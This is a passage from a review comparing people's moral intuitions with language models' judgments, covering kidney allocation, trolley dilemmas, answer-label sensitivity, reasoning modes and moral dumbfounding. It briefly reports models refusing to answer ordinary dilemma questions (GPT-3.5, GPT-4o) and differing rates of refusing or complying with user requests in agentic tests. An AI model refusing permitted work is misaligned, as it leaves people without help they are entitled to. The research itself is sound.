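A fairer way to compare uncertainty is to let both people and models decline to choose. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) did this in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, using pairs of imaginary patients who both need the only available kidney. They took the pairs and people's choices from earlier experiments. In one set of 14 pairs, the patients differ in age, how much they drink and how many people depend on them. Each model went through the set 60 times.

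When people had to pick a patient, they chose the less popular one 17.31% of the time. The models did so between 0.24% and 6.19% of the time. The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across the whole range of pairs, but the models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin more often than the other models, though much less often than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" somewhat changed the answers of two models, but indecision remained rare.

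Whether a person asks for a coin flip gives some indication of how strong their intuition is, because someone strongly drawn to one patient has little reason to ask for one. But the measure is imperfect. In Fetzer's *Who gets the kidney?* (2026), an article from Penn State, Hosseini suggests that people may express indecision because they don't want to accept agency. Someone could feel quite sure who should get the kidney and still prefer not to be the one who decides.

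The models agreed with people most where people agreed with one another. In pairs of patients where one was better on every attribute, typically more than 90% of people chose that patient, and so did the models. In pairs that earlier researchers had designed to divide people, most models often chose the patient favored by a minority of people. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant was expected to add, and less to how long a patient had waited. A test made up mostly of one-sided cases will therefore overstate how closely a model matches people.

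The models also combined considerations differently from people. In another experiment, 289 people compared eight patients who were young or old, drank rarely or often, and either were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People generally put youth ahead of light drinking, but they might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Each of these rules gives the popular answer in many pairs without weighing one consideration against another.

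Dickerson and colleagues then tried to eliminate the difference through training. They took 132 people who had each made 40 choices, trained four smaller models on the first 30 and tested them on the last ten. Training raised the share of choices the most accurate model predicted from 58% to 77%. But a decision tree, a simple program that sorts patients by a series of questions about their attributes, reached 78% after training on the same choices, and nobody would credit it with moral intuitions.

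Training also made the models choose the coin flip more often, but usually not on the same pairs as people. More than 60% of the models' coin flips were on pairs where the person had picked a patient, and when the person had chosen the coin, the models did not choose it more than 75% of the time.

### Trolley problems, newer models and other populations

People disagree about many sacrificial dilemmas. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, gave 41 moral dilemmas, most of them versions of the trolley problem, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini, and collected 20,498 answers. On average, the models chose to intervene, sacrificing some people to save others, 64% of the time, compared with 52% for people. The models' answers also depended only weakly on how acceptable people had found intervening in each dilemma, so the models differed from people in more than their overall willingness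 to intervene.

GPT-3.5 supplied about 60% of the answers in the averages and often refused to decide, which the researchers counted as choosing not to intervene. GPT-4 and o3-mini intervened more often, so the gap between them and humans is wider than the average suggests. Some of the human figures came from psychology experiments, but others came from a website of absurd trolley problems, where visitors may not answer as they would in a serious study.

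Engel and colleagues also told the models that human dignity forbids weighing one life against another. The rate of intervention fell to 29% across the three models, although GPT-4 largely did not follow the instruction. A person who followed it might reject a sacrifice that still seemed intuitively right, which is the kind of conflict that both Haidt and Huemer describe. We can't tell from the models' answers whether anything like that intuition remained after the instruction changed the verdict.

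The published version of this research adds four models from other developers. According to its abstract, reproduced in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (Roth, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people, and Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo were strongly utilitarian. The strength of utilitarian bias therefore varies between models. Developers use different training text and preference training, and either could explain the variation.

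*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gives a more mixed picture. It compares answers from ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet on 12 scenarios with those of 1,675 Persian speakers in Iran, most of them Muslim, who had answered in Persian or a second language. Both models refused to push the man off the footbridge, while 36% of people were willing to. When the scenario also offered a switch, both models chose it.

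In another scenario, a hospital director can take his own son off a ventilator to save five other patients. Both models and just over half of the people approved. In a variant, moving the son to a better hospital would save him but infect nurses who could die. Both models opposed the move, but 47% of people accepted it. The models gave utilitarian answers in some cases and deontological ones in others. These answers are consistent with the results of Engel and colleagues, because a model can refuse to push the man and still intervene more often than people do across 41 dilemmas. Cheung and colleagues, however, found that models favour inaction more strongly than people do.

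The comparison has weak points. The researchers used the models' public chat pages, recorded one answer to each question for their main analysis, and insisted on a choice when a model replied that an AI has no moral preferences. But it does show that a single answer can't match human ratings when people disagree. Given three options, 27% of the Iranian participants chose to push the man, 34% to flip the switch and 39% to do nothing. At best a model's answer can match the largest group, which may be different in another country.

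### Answers that depend on the label

A model's moral verdicts can be meaningfully compared with people's only if they are stable. In the Moral Machine experiment, people decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto later gave several models the same kind of choice, with the options labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and reported that the models shared some human preferences, such as saving more people. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated this with a small Llama 2 model and got the same results. But when they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" and left the descriptions alone, almost all of the model's apparent preferences reversed.

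This was partly because of how Takemoto's program arranged the choices. The option that spared pets and killed humans appeared as "Case 1" about three times as often as the option that did the opposite. A model that always answered "Case 1", regardless of the descriptions, would therefore seem to prefer pets.

Oh and Demberg corrected the imbalance and tested more models. The new labels changed 53% of answers from the Llama 2 model, 38% from a Mistral model, 36% from a small Llama 3 model and 20% from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Some of these answers would probably have changed anyway, because the program selected tokens partly at random. The larger models were more consistent, and newer ones may be even more so. As in the kidney study, problems arose mainly in real dilemmas. When no values conflicted, the models mostly gave the right answer whatever the format.

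Wording also affects people's moral verdicts. In Petrinovich and O'Neill's experiment, verdicts depended on whether the description mentioned a death or saving five people. But death and rescue bear on the moral question, and it is possible to see why mentioning one of them would affect someone's intuition. The difference between a number and a letter has no bearing on who should live, so when it decides a model's answer, there is no moral judgment to compare with a human one.

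### Is a popular position an intuition?

Korotkova and Deviatko (2025), in *Moral Intuitions and Moral Judgments in Humans and Large Language Models (LLMs)*, describe two experiments that gave ChatGPT the same moral dilemmas. The first tested whether it could reproduce people's most popular moral intuitions, and the second whether it could produce full moral reasoning like the justifications people had given in an online survey. They report that ChatGPT can correctly guess the most popular positions, but that its texts do not fully reflect how people decide, including the contradictions involved. Their conference abstract gives no figures, so it's hard to judge how large the shortfall was.

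An intuition belongs to one person, but the first experiment treats the answer a group gives most often as an intuition. Almost everyone agrees that drivers should stop at a red light, but many would say so because they know the rule. Some of the 36% of Iranian participants who would push the man may hold that unpopular position intuitively.

Popular positions are still some guide to intuitions. Most people in Bago and De Neys's experiment gave the same verdict after deliberation as they had given in a hurry, so for dilemmas like theirs, a model that matches people's considered verdicts will usually also match their hurried ones. It could match the content of those hurried judgments without sharing the intuitions behind them.

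The question researchers ask the model matters. In Grizzard's study, models predicted how people would rate each situation, whereas Schröder and colleagues gave models the same instructions they had given people, which ask how ethical the act is. A person can answer these two questions differently. For example, she might find an act harmless but say that most people would condemn it. When a model gives the same rating to both questions, researchers can't tell from the rating whether it has a moral view separate from its estimate of other people's.

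### Performance and competence

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2026, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Roughly, a model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. They argue that current tests do not prove competence, although developers need to know whether a model is competent before anyone relies on it for tasks such as allocating organs. According to UAB, a co-author's university, they regard competence as probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

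A model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. More agreement on familiar cases can't rule this out, because a good imitation would agree too. They recommend adversarial tests alongside confirmatory ones. The rewording experiment is a good example of an adversarial test, since a model that relies on familiar phrases will give the wrong answer about the rightfully convicted prisoners. They also point out that moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, and that a model used worldwide has to deal with people whose moral standards differ. Agreement with the majority of one sample is a poor measure of how well a model handles either.

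A model that worked carefully through the relevant considerations could be competent in this sense without having any intuitions. A model that reproduced people's intuitions exactly would also be swayed, as they are, by the wording that Petrinovich and O'Neill used, and would be less competent to that extent.

A mismatch between model and human ratings can be more informative about intuition than a match. GPT-4o-mini rated a campaign for innocent prisoners almost the same as a campaign for guilty ones, so the process behind its ratings gave little weight to guilt, which mattered a great deal to people. To make a match more informative, researchers can write new cases so that a model can't rely on memory of published ones, and choose cases that divide people so that simply sorting them into good and bad isn't enough. But even a perfect match on such cases would not show whether the model had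 its verdict from the start or needed reasoning to reach it.

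## What changes when a model reasons before it answers

Many recent models can answer the same question with or without written reasoning, so researchers can compare two answers from one model, much as the two-response design compares two answers from one person. But a deadline affects a person differently than turning off reasoning affects a model, so the model's two answers may not correspond to an intuition and a considered view.

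### What the switch removes

With thinking mode switched off, a model can't write down a consideration, return to it and raise an objection that changes the verdict before it answers. Its parameters stay the same, including every change from preference training and training on written reasoning. Training on many worked arguments may have made the model more likely to reach their conclusions even when it writes none of the steps, as a person's earlier reasoning can shape a quick answer.

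In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski gave OpenAI models puzzles with no moral content whose tempting first answer is wrong. As the older models grew larger, they gave the tempting answer more often, as people tend to. The first ChatGPT models mostly avoided it, even when the researchers prevented them from writing out any steps. This result may not carry over to moral dilemmas, which have no agreed answers, but it does show that models can give better first answers without writing out any reasoning as they answer.

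Turning off thinking mode doesn't always stop a model from reasoning in writing. In *ABHBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an android should shoot another android to obtain information that humans need for their safety. In the part they print of a response from Claude Sonnet 3.7 without thinking mode, the model gives a numbered list of at least seven considerations before its refusal. To get a first-pass judgment, a researcher also has to make the model give its verdict first.

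Telling a model to "answer quickly" adds a few tokens to the prompt but imposes no deadline, and the model still goes through the same layers for each word it writes. Its answer may be shorter. Its verdict may also change, because the instruction makes the sort of thing that hurried people write more probable, but that would be closer to imitating a hurried person than to making a hurried judgment.

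The same instruction is also weak when researchers give it to people. In *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), which compares models and people on how long events seem to last, 60 participants were told to rely on their first intuition and respond quickly. They answered 25 questions in about eight minutes, or about 19 seconds each, which leaves time for some deliberation.

Time pressure does more than shorten people's deliberation. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026) cites experiments on social decisions in which it strengthened the leanings people already had, or changed which features of a choice they attended to. A model in instant mode has the whole question available and doesn't skim it to save time. Only an experiment can show whether its answers resemble those of people in a hurry.

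### One hundred cases with and without reasoning

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compares each model with itself, changing only the reasoning setting and keeping the parameters fixed. Madur wrote 100 scenarios for the test. Fifteen were trolley problems and similar dilemmas, and 25 concerned themes such as care, loyalty and sanctity. Another 20 were ten stories in two wordings each, and 30 were ten stories in three versions each, with different kinds of people in each version. The last ten were about current issues such as predictive policing.

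Five models answered each scenario three times in instant mode and three times in thinking mode, which produced 2,963 usable responses out of 3,000. Each response had to contain a verdict, a yes-or-no judgment and a confidence rating. The model also had to pick the ethical framework it had applied from a list of six and give its reasons in two or three sentences. Madur took the majority judgment from each set of three and counted a flip when it differed between the two modes.

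| Model | Average reasoning tokens in thinking mode | Verdicts that flipped | Stated frameworks that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning rarely changed a verdict, and some of the flips were probably chance. When a model judged each of the 100 scenarios three times in the same mode, its verdicts varied on as many as seven of them. Two batches of instant answers would therefore also differ on a few scenarios, and researchers would need to count those differences to work out how many flips to attribute to reasoning.

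The models changed their stated framework more often than their verdict, but the framework labels were also less stable to begin with, varying between repeated answers on 4 to 22 scenarios. The labels did not all shift in the same direction. DeepSeek-V3.1 called itself utilitarian in 43% of instant answers and 48% of thinking answers. GPT-5.5 used both the utilitarian and the deontological label slightly more often when it reasoned, and the other three models hardly changed. No single model's shifts were statistically significant.

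The older version of dual-process theory suggests that reasoning should produce more utilitarian answers, but the labels show no general shift in that direction. The labels are weak evidence, though, because a model that names its framework after giving a verdict may be justifying the verdict post hoc. Madur also searched the reasoning for words associated with each framework. For three models, the framework whose words appeared most often matched the label at least 90% of the time. The match rate was 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude, but only 25 of Claude's 286 reasoning texts contained any of the words.

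### Where the models disagreed

In instant mode, all five models gave the same majority verdict on 79 scenarios. At least one model gave a different verdict on each of the other 21, which included the footbridge dilemma, animal research and a driverless-car case. Madur measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if all raters agree and about 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Over all 100 scenarios, alpha was 0.78 in instant mode and 0.79 in thinking mode. On the 21 disputed scenarios, it was 0.08 in instant mode.

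That near-chance figure makes the models sound more divided than they were. Madur selected the 21 scenarios because the models disagreed on them, which partly explains the low agreement. When five models answer yes or no, any disagreement must be four against one or three against two. A four-to-one split leaves six of the ten possible pairs of models in agreement, and a three-to-two split leaves four. The average was 5.4 pairs, so about 15 of the 21 splits must have been four against one. In the footbridge dilemma, for example, Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to permit the push.

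With reasoning, the average on these scenarios rose to 6.7 pairs. Agreement increased on ten of them, decreased on four and stayed the same on seven, and alpha rose to 0.23. Madur calls this result suggestive because it would not remain significant after a correction for the number of comparisons in the study. The increase may also partly reflect selection, since scenarios chosen for disagreement in one set of answers will tend to show less of it in the next, even if the models haven't changed. Likewise, the 79 unanimous scenarios could not gain agreement, and four of them lost some. A second set of instant answers would show how much of the change is due to reasoning.

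Reasoning also made three models' verdicts more consistent across versions of a story that differed only in the kind of person involved. DeepSeek's verdicts varied in three of the ten stories in instant mode and in one in thinking mode. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two stories to one. Madur concludes that thinking mode is a defensible default where fairness matters. But these are changes of only one or two stories per model, and not every difference in verdict is unfair. In a story about stealing food, DeepSeek's instant answers excused an unemployed parent whose children had not eaten for two days but condemned a professional who simply didn't pay, which is a reasonable distinction.

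### The limits of the comparison

Madur tested no people, so we can't tell from the study whether the instant or the thinking answers were more like human ones. In Bago and De Neys's two-response experiment, people changed their answers in about 16% of cases, more often than any of the five models did. But all of Bago and De Neys's dilemmas involved sacrificing someone, while many of Madur's scenarios were easy enough for every model to agree. Madur's prompt also told the models to analyse each scenario "carefully" in both modes, whereas psychologists who want first impressions ask people to answer without careful analysis.

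The models also differed widely in how much they reasoned. Claude averaged 33 tokens, which is a sentence or two, and Qwen averaged 2,639, which would fill several pages. Claude may have kept its verdicts because it hardly reasoned at all. That can't fully explain stable verdicts, since Gemini wrote 16 times as much as Claude and changed its verdicts just as rarely. But Google offers no setting that turns Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning off completely, so Madur compared minimal with low reasoning for that model. For GPT-5.5, Madur compared no reasoning with medium.

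Many of the scenarios come from well-known debates in moral philosophy, which almost certainly appeared in the training data of all five models. A model that has learned the usual answer to the switch dilemma is unlikely to change it after reasoning. The low flip rates may therefore apply more to familiar cases than to moral judgment in general.

### Reasons before and after a choice

Researchers can also vary whether a model reasons before or after it chooses. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) used 640 cases in which a driverless car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. The cases differed in the size of the groups and in the age, gender, fitness and social status of the people in them. In one condition, the model reasoned step by step and then chose. In the other, it chose first and then gave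 its reasons, so its choice was close to an instant answer.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 kinds. Half were consequentialist, meaning they concern outcomes, such as the number of lives saved or a person's future contribution to society. The other half were deontological, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. Samway and colleagues then scored each model from −1, if all its reasons were deontological, to +1, if all were consequentialist.

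The scores suggest that models appealed to outcomes less when they reasoned before choosing. Reasons given before the choice had an average score of 0.052, compared with 0.230 for reasons given after it. The paper's abstract goes further and concludes that reasoning before a choice tends to favour deontological principles, but an average just above zero means that deontological and outcome-based reasons were almost balanced. Yet models chose to save the larger group more often when they reasoned first, 79% of the time compared with 64% when they did not.

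The scoring explains part of this odd combination. The idea that all lives have equal value counts as a deontological reason, but it also supports saving five people over one. Models that gave this reason more often also saved the larger group more often. The score for reasons also covers all 640 cases, and in half of them the groups were the same size, so counting lives could not settle the choice.

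Samway and colleagues suggest that models that choose before reasoning rely more on learned associations with kinds of people, and then justify the choice by its outcome. For example, a model might save one doctor instead of five criminals and then mention the doctor's value to society. This would be post-hoc justification much as Haidt describes it in people. The order of the text can't prove that the justification is post-hoc, since a model may ignore reasons it wrote before choosing.

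Choosing first made a difference of 15 percentage points here, while Madur found few changes of verdict. Differences between the models may explain this, since many that Samway and colleagues tested were older or smaller and had no special training in reasoning. The cases may also matter, because Madur's models could rely on familiar answers, while a choice between two executives and one homeless person has no standard answer in the philosophical literature.

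Samway and colleagues also compared six models trained to reason with similar ordinary models prompted to reason before answering. The models trained to reason chose to save the larger group more often in all six pairs, though by only two points in two of them. Their reasons were also more consequentialist in five of the six pairs. Prompting a model to reason before answering made its reasons less consequentialist than those it gave after answering, whereas training in reasoning was associated with more consequentialist reasons. We therefore need to specify which kind of reasoning we mean when we describe its effect on a model's morals.

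These cases also differ from the sacrificial dilemmas in the timed experiments on people. The car will kill someone whatever the model chooses, and nobody has to push a bystander to save the others. Choosing to save the larger group therefore doesn't require overcoming the aversion to harming someone by hand that Greene's theory relies on.

### Are instant answers more human?

*Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs*, a study from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, makes the stronger claim in its abstract that models without reasoning align more closely with human intuitions than models that reason. The study used taboo cases, trolley problems and conflicts between principles for AI systems. Reasoning models tended to favour consequentialist or rule-based choices and sometimes overrode autonomy and privacy.

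If correct, this finding would be good evidence that deliberation moves models away from people's first judgments. But the abstract includes no figures, model names or mention of human participants, so it's unclear whose intuitions the models matched or whether those people had to answer quickly. If the standard was the most popular answer in ordinary surveys, the study compared verdicts, as most tests of agreement do. Until the human data are clear, the study's result is a hypothesis worth testing.

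It is also unclear from the abstract whether the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same models or compared different models, which would differ in much more than reasoning. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers to the switch and footbridge dilemmas than GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and several versions of the prompt.

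The original prompt referred to the trolley problem by name and included the question "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o's answer was yes in 14% of its responses, and 69% were refusals or had no clear answer. When Himmelreich described the dilemma in full, its answer was yes every time. When he asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, its answer was yes 99% of the time. Most of the apparent difference in moral outlook came from GPT-4o's refusals and unclear answers to the original question.

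Himmelreich blames the advisory wording "Should I", but the version that described the dilemma apparently kept those words and still got a yes every time. The two questions also differ in meaning, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. His main point, that a difference between two models on one prompt is poor evidence about reasoning, doesn't depend on that explanation.

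More of the difference remained on the footbridge dilemma. GPT-4o did not approve of the push under any wording. When the prompt described the case, the reasoning model o3-mini approved 71% of the time and o3, also a reasoning model, 43%. When the question was about permissibility, however, o3 approved 9% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, approved 92% of the time. Reasoning may have made these models more likely to approve of the push, but the wording had at least as large an effect.

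### How to test people and models on the same cases

A limited search found no study that timed people and also compared a model's answers with and without reasoning on the same moral cases. Li and colleagues come closest. They took their main scenarios from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game that gives players a countdown for most moral choices. The models had no countdown, so a difference between players and models could come from the time limit or from many other things.

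In the same research, the effect of thinking mode on Claude Sonnet 3.7 varied across three short written dilemmas, so each case needs separate attention. When sacrificing an android would save intelligence that could save a human, the model chose the sacrifice 61% of the time without thinking mode and 96% of the time with it. When the choice was simply between an android and a human, the rate rose only from 94% to 97%. In the case about shooting an android for information, it rose from 1% to 3%.

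A proper test would start with new cases that divide people, each in several wordings. One group would answer each case twice, following the two-response design, first with a deadline and a memory task and then without hurry. A second group would give only the unhurried answer, a control that *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) suggests. If the two groups' unhurried answers differed, having to answer early probably influenced the first group's.

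Researchers would also need to allow for guessing. Suppose that a share *g* of hurried answers are coin flips and that the other people approve of an act with probability *p*. Then

observed approval = (1 − *g*) × *p* + *g* × 0.5

If *p* is 10% and *g* is 20%, the observed figure is 18%. A model that approved 10% of the time in instant mode would match people's real first judgments but appear eight points too strict. Researchers can estimate *g* from very easy cases. Everybody should divert a trolley toward a pile of sand, so if 10% of hurried people refuse, about 20% of the whole group is probably guessing.

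The models would answer identically worded questions in instant and thinking modes, giving the verdict first in instant mode. Each mode should use a separate conversation, because a model might repeat an earlier answer from the same one. Researchers should run instant mode twice to measure chance variation, and allow several lengths of reasoning in thinking mode. They should also collect all the answers at about the same time. Himmelreich got 30% approval from GPT-4o on one day and 14% nine days later, with the same prompt and model version.

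### A worked example

Suppose researchers ran this test with four cases and three models. All the numbers in the table are invented. They are the percentages of answers that approve of the act, first from hurried people or models in instant mode, then from unhurried people or models in thinking mode.

| Case (invented data) | People | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 → 30 | 80 → 85 | 0 → 10 | 20 → 10 |
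| 2 | 40 → 45 | 60 → 65 | 20 → 25 | 40 → 35 |
| 3 | 60 → 65 | 40 → 45 | 40 → 45 | 60 → 55 |
| 4 | 80 → 80 | 20 → 25 | 60 → 60 | 80 → 80 |
| Average | 50 → 55 | 50 → 55 | 30 → 35 | 50 → 45 |

Models can be compared with people on three measures. The level is the average approval in the first answers. The direction of change is whether average approval rises or falls with more time or reasoning. Agreement across cases is the correlation between the model's first answers and people's hurried ones. Each model in the table matches people on only two of the three.

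Model X's average approval matches people's and changes in the same direction after reasoning. But in its first answers, it approves most strongly of the acts that hurried people approve of least. The correlation between the two sets of answers is −1, so the model's first answers don't depend on the cases in the way people's do.

Model Y's answers have a correlation of 1 with those of hurried people and change exactly as theirs do in every case, but they are 20 points stricter throughout. Preference training that makes a model more cautious could cause this without reducing its sensitivity to the details of a case. This is a smaller failure than Model X's for a question about intuition. It would matter more to someone using the model to predict how many people will object to a policy.

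Model Z's first answers match those of hurried people in every case. Reasoning then makes the model less approving, while extra time makes people more approving. Model Z is the best of the three for questions only about first judgments, but its answers after reasoning are unsuitable for predicting what people will decide after reflection.

The example also shows how hard it is to establish that a model matches hurried people specifically. People's hurried and unhurried answers correlate at 0.998 because most answers change little. Models Y and Z correlate perfectly with the hurried answers, so they match the unhurried ones almost as well. To tell which group a model matches better, researchers need cases where extra time clearly changes people's answers. They could find these in a pilot study, but would then have to retest them on new participants because some of the differences in the pilot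 would be due to chance.

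## Harmless taboo cases and condemnation without reasons

Psychologists can ask people why they condemn an act and then argue against each reason, instead of changing how long people have to reason. If someone still condemns the act after running out of reasons, the verdict probably didn't depend on them. This continued condemnation is called moral dumbfounding. Haidt's theory of quick intuitions predicts it, but critics think it is mostly a product of the interview.

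### The original interviews

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, interviewed roughly 30 University of Virginia students. In their best-known story, an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, decide to have sex while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy the experience, choose not to repeat it and keep it as a secret that brings them closer. The researchers wrote the story to rule out the usual objections about harm.

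Each student first said whether the act was OK. If a student said no, the interviewer asked why and then played devil's advocate. The interviewer told students who mentioned inbreeding that the couple had used contraception, and told those who predicted emotional damage that no harm had occurred. The interviewer also argued that an act isn't wrong just because it is disgusting. Finally, the student said whether the judgment still stood. The researchers looked for students who dropped their arguments but kept condemning the act, saying it was "just wrong" or admitting they couldn't explain why.

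At first, 20% of the students said the act was OK, and by the end 32% did. Later writers put the rate of dumbfounding at 68%, but that figure includes everyone who still disapproved, whether or not they had a reason left.

The students also judged a story about cannibalism and the case of the man who steals a drug for his wife. The researchers included the theft as a contrast because they expected the students to reason about it dispassionately. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the interviewer also dipped a sterilised cockroach in juice and asked the students to drink it, and asked them to sign away their souls. The researchers expected them to refuse without being able to say why. Refusing the juice is hardly a moral judgment, so people may be unable to explain many of their strong reactions, including those that aren't moral.

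### Whether people believe the story

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, objected that most people don't believe the act is harmless. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unaffected (25) or that there would be no bad consequences (20).

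The researchers then interviewed 28 other students much as Haidt's team had. Of the 21 who condemned the act, none changed their verdict, and 15 appeared dumbfounded, agreeing at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 also said they couldn't believe that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most explained that they had felt pressure to drop their reasons or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm occurred. Ten students had given reasons that didn't depend on harm, such as that incest is inherently immoral, and seven of them still eventually said that they had no strong reason.

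In a third study, 53 students answered surveys several weeks apart. Only 14 believed both that Julie and Mark came to no harm and that breaking a moral norm is acceptable if nobody is harmed. Ten of them had said the act was OK. When interviewed, one of the other four changed her verdict, one gave up the principle about harm, and one said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth kept his condemnation and couldn't reconcile it with his other answers. Royzman and colleagues estimate the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53. One in 14 may be the fairer figure, since the other 39 had a possible reason to object, but 14 people are too few to give a precise rate.

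A defender of Haidt can reply that people may expect harm because the act already seems wrong to them. Royzman and colleagues accept that this happens, but they argue that someone who sincerely expects harm has a reason to condemn the act, wherever the expectation came from. This is a good response to the claim that people have no reasons, but it doesn't address Haidt's other claim, that people's reasons did not produce their verdicts.

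### Replications with a stricter measure

For over a decade, the only evidence for dumbfounding was the small 2000 study, which was never peer reviewed. McHugh, McGann and colleagues repeated the interviews and developed a computer version in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017). *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Participants rate an act, then read three counterarguments and say after each whether they still think the act is wrong and whether they have a reason. They then read a defence of the act and choose one of three answers: there is nothing wrong with it, it is wrong but they can't think of a reason, or it is wrong and they can give a valid reason. Participants count as dumbfounded only if they choose the second answer.

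In the two 2017 studies that used this measure, 20% and 16% of participants were dumbfounded. Including people who wrote things like "It's just wrong" raised the figures to 32% and 24%. Royzman and colleagues would not include them, because such a remark may be a clumsy statement of a principle. In the interviews, people who admitted having no reason had been silent for longer and had tried more times to find one, so they don't seem to have admitted it just to avoid the effort of looking.

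In 2020, the same group answered Royzman directly in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, arguing that his method wrongly counted many people as having a reason and so excluded them. According to their later summary, his method had a false exclusion rate of 50%, while theirs had a rate of less than 10% and still classified 17% to 19% of participants as dumbfounded by the incest story.

The 2023 research extended the test to students in China, Indian adults, and a mixed sample mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. In the Chinese and Indian groups that judged four cases each, about half the participants were dumbfounded at least once. The footbridge dilemma dumbfounded 26% of the Indian participants and the incest story 18%, even though it is easy to give a reason for not pushing a man to his death. Admitting to having no reason is therefore not specific to reactions to taboos.

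The mixed sample judged a milder case, in which a family cooks and eats their dog after a car kills it. Of the 215 people who rated the case, 162 said it was wrong, and the counterarguments hardly changed the average rating. Only 41 chose "wrong" without a reason, while 130 said they could give one. Dumbfounding therefore appears to be real but uncommon. A model that always gives a reason for condemning the family would resemble most people.

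### The dead-dog study

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, a 2025 preprint, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5. In the first study, the models judged taboo acts that harm nobody but that people strongly condemn. Their judgments were similar to people's but slightly more lenient, as they condemned the acts less and were less inclined to have someone prevent them. The abstract gives no percentages, so the size of the difference is unclear.

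The difference also depends on which people the models are compared with. Haidt and other colleagues had used the dog story in 1993, along with stories about cleaning a bathroom with the national flag and having sex with a dead chicken. Royzman and colleagues report that well-off participants in Philadelphia generally didn't consider such acts wrong if they saw no harm to others. Poorer participants, especially in Brazil, were more likely to condemn some of them. A model could be more lenient than one of these groups and stricter than another.

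The study's main evidence for something like intuition is that the models' ratings of how wrong an act was depended on their ratings of how much it bothered them, not of how harmful it was. The preprint treats this as the key pattern in human moral intuition. Royzman's third study found a different pattern in people. Expecting damage to the siblings' relationship predicted condemnation, and disgust no longer did once the analysis included that expectation. The models therefore fit Haidt's account of people better than Royzman's, and psychologists still disagree about which account is right.

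The choice of cases could also have produced this result. If a model accepts that every act is harmless and rates the harm of each at 1, the harm ratings can't predict anything because they never vary. Ratings of "bothersome" and "wrong" may rise together simply because people use the two words about the same acts. To find out whether harm affects the models' judgments, researchers would need to include acts that differ clearly in harm.

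The second study tested GPT-5 in an agentic mode, in which a model carries out tasks for a user. The model consistently condemned the taboo acts but often complied when a user directly asked for help with them. It always refused in a control case where the user stated a malicious purpose.

People might show the same gap between judging and helping. Someone could think it wrong to eat a dead pet and still tell a neighbour how long to cook the meat, since the neighbour is harming nobody. The abstract reports no human figures for helping, so we don't know whether GPT-5 is unusual. The gap might also come from GPT-5's safety training, which OpenAI describes as a way to prevent disallowed content, because a harmless meal may not count as disallowed. Other developers' models might behave differently. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 complied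 with only 24% of requests that would violate a deontological principle, while Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused.

The abstract's findings show that models condemn harmless taboo acts, which is where a dumbfounding interview begins. The abstract doesn't mention rebuttals of the models' reasons or models admitting that they have none, so it doesn't establish whether they continue to condemn the acts when their reasons fail.

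### Why a model might condemn without a reason

If a model went through the whole interview, conceded every point and still called the act wrong, it might have something like an intuition, meaning that features of the act lead to condemnation without any steps of argument. The link between "bothersome" and "wrong" supports this only weakly, for the reasons above. The idea fits GPT-4o better than o1-preview, which reasons before it answers and so doesn't give an immediate judgment.

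Alternatively, the model may be repeating condemnations that are common in its training text. People write that incest and cannibalism are wrong far more often than they explain why, so a model could learn the verdict without any argument for it. People may learn taboos in much the same way. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* proposes that people learn to classify taboo acts as wrong through encounters in which someone expresses disgust and changes the subject, which leaves them with a firm verdict and little practice in defending it. If this theory is right, a condemnation learned from other people can still be an intuition. An inability to go beyond the examples it has read would count against a model.

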